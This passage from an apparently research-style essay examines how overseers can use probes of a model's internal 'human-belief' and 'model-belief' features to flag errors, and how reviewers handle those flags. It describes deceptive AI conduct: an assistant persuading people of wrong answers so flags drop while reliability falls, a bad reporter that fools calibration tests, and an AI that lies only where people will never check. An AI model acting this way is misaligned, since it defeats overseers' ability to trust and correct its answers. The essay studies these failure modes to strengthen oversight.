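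| People wrong | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Model wrong | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Flags | 39 | 24 | 16 |
| Unflagged and right | 53 | 68 | 72 |
| Unflagged and wrong | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Error rate of unflagged answers | 13% | 11% | 14% |

If people correct their own mistakes without adopting the model's mistakes, flags fall from 39 to 24 and the endorsed answers become more reliable. If the assistant also persuades people of four wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected, flags fall further, to 16, but the endorsed answers become less reliable than they were at the start, so an organization that measured success by the number of flags would prefer the worse assistant.

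In the extreme case, the assistant persuades people of everything the model believes. People and the model are then wrong on the same 15 questions, so the system flags nothing and endorses the model's answer every time, just as it would if the overseers had trusted the model-belief feature from the start.

Strong persuasion is a realistic concern. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That doesn't show that AI persuades people equally well of true and false answers to technical questions. Overseers could measure this by having the assistant argue for the wrong answer on some questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. If many judges accepted the wrong answers, a drop in flags would be poor evidence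 that people had learned anything.

Even after human understanding improves, the human-belief feature may keep indicating the old view until overseers put the new evidence in the prompt or retrain the model. Retraining could move the features, in which case the overseers would have to find them again.

### Testing which feature stays confident

If overseers could identify the model-belief feature, they wouldn't need to settle every flagged question separately. They would still be trusting one feature, but they would have evidence that it was the right one. Burns's test is meant to provide this evidence by using questions that a model can answer but people can't, on which only the model-belief feature should still give confident predictions.

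Overseers can use the test without knowing the correct answers. Suppose they choose 20 open questions on which experts have no view. One probe gives a confident reading on 17 of them, and another on only two. The first probe is much more likely to track the model's belief. If the model has no belief about the answers either, both probes should give few confident readings, and the test is inconclusive.

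The test depends on probes that can give uncertain readings. If the probes are overconfident, like those of Canavan and colleagues, the human-belief feature could give confident readings on nearly all 20 questions even though people have no view. Overseers could check for this beforehand with questions that have no answer, such as claims about invented places, and discard probes that give confident readings on them.

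The Alignment Research Center describes a bad reporter that would pass even with well-calibrated probes. In the SmartVault, it would work as follows:

1. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, and how likely each one is.
2. It picks one of those situations at random, in proportion to its likelihood. The AI's internal state serves as the source of randomness.
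3. It answers every question as if that situation were real.

When people can see what is happening, only one situation is possible, so the reporter's answers match the labels. When a person would think it equally likely that someone had or had not tampered with the camera, the reporter confidently answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. A feature that worked this way would stay confident where people are unsure, but its answers would add nothing to what people already know about the truth. Checking its answers for contradictions might not expose it, because they all describe the same imagined situation.

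Other tests have a similar problem. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to get an honest reporter and received 197 proposals. One idea was to make small changes to a situation and see whether the reporter's answers changed abruptly. For example, in a series of robberies, a thief might put a screen showing a fake video in front of the camera, faster each time, until in the tenth robbery the screen goes up between two frames. A reporter that imitates people would then switch from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", although almost nothing had changed in the room. But the AI's representation might be just as abrupt. If it stored its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" would barely change the representation but would describe a very different situation.

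These examples show that such tests can fail, not that they usually will. Nobody appears to have found a feature in a language model that picks a possible world at random. Still, overseers need strong evidence before they act. In the earlier example, where a mistake loses four times what a right action gains, a 10% chance that the dissenting feature was a stray was enough to make doing nothing the better choice. By the same break-even rule, the overseers would need to be about 95% sure that they had found the model-belief feature.

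### Labels from errors people have corrected

Questions that people get wrong would provide the most direct evidence against the human-belief feature. Past mistakes, such as belief in the luminiferous aether, probably won't help, because a current model's human-belief feature should classify them as false, just as a truth feature would. Asking the model to play a Victorian scientist is unlikely to solve this, because Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play changed a model's answers far more than its internal representation of truth.

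A better source would be a model whose training data ended before people corrected the mistake. For example, overseers could ask a model trained before May 2026 about Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Its human-belief feature should favor the answer mathematicians expected then, and the correct answer is now known. OpenAI's October release could supply more cases. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234. Only problems where mathematicians had leaned toward the wrong answer would count against the human-belief feature.

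The number of labels might not be the main obstacle, because even a short list could separate the human-belief feature from the model-belief feature. In the frontier case, the model is right on 32 of the 40 questions that people get wrong. On ten labeled questions like these, the model-belief feature would get about eight right and the human-belief feature none. A short list would only separate them if the older model already represented the right answers, which it might not have done if they emerged only after hours of written reasoning or from a more capable model.

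It is much less clear that the result would carry over to other subjects, because most of the October labels would concern mathematics, where an answer follows from definitions. A probe that passed there could track something other than truth on questions about medicine or whether a plan is safe. Canavan and colleagues found that a probe trained on number comparisons followed political stance instead of factual correctness. Overseers would need corrected mistakes from each subject where they planned to use the feature, and some subjects have very few with a known date and a reliable answer.

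Corrected mistakes are also unrepresentative, because they are the ones people found. Tests that use planted tampering have the same weakness, because they include only tricks a person could devise. A feature that tracked what people would conclude after ten more years of research could pass every test based on mistakes they corrected within ten years, but it would fail on mistakes they never discover.

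A feature that represented what a misaligned AI would say could also pass, if that AI expected people to learn the answers. So labels from corrected errors could rule out a feature that represented people's old beliefs but leave one that represented what an AI would say if it lied only about things people would never check.

### Sending flags to reviewers

Human review is the simplest way to follow up a flag, and a large study in clinics shows that it can work. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reported on a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. It tested a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. Green means no concern, yellow is advisory, and red means the clinician should look again. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors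 among clinicians who had the tool.

The effect of the alerts depended heavily on what the clinicians did. The tool also ran in the comparison group, where clinicians couldn't see its alerts, and about 40% of their visits ended with a red alert outstanding. The figure was about 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts. In an early period, before Penda actively encouraged its clinicians to use the tool, the two groups had similar rates, so displaying the alerts did little by itself.

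The clinic's 40% alert rate is close to the 39% flag rate in the frontier case, but reviewing a clinic alert is very different from reviewing a frontier flag. The alert came with an explanation of the possible mistake, which the clinician could check against the patient's symptoms or standard guidelines. A disagreement flag on a frontier question may come with no explanation, and there is no guideline to check it against. The clinic results are therefore better evidence about flags on settled questions, where a reviewer can often tell on a second look which answer was right.

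Even when reviewers can confirm a problem, they may not be able to keep up. Anthropic publishes a ledger of software flaws that its AI models have found. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger, and a repair takes more work than a review. But the backlog was large even though engineers can usually test a software flaw, which isn't true of most frontier answers.

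The same thing could happen to a flag system. Suppose it receives 10,000 settled questions a week and reviewers can handle 200 flags. At the earlier flag rate of 3%, the system raises 300 flags a week, so the backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 5,200 after a year. The ten stray features from the earlier example increased the flag rate to 42%. At that rate, the system raises 4,200 flags a week, and reviewers see fewer than one in 20.

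Suppose that ten flags each week concern serious dangers, but nothing distinguishes them from the others. Reviewers who choose flags at random would see about seven of the ten each week when there are 300 flags, but on average one every two weeks when there are 4,200. Removing stray features could therefore prevent more harm than hiring a few more reviewers.

Reviewers can start with the flagged questions on which a mistake would do the most damage, even if they don't know which feature is right. In monitoring, they can reject a flagged plan within minutes and ask for another. When people want the answer itself, reviewers have to find out which feature is right, and resolving a single flag may take as long as a research project.
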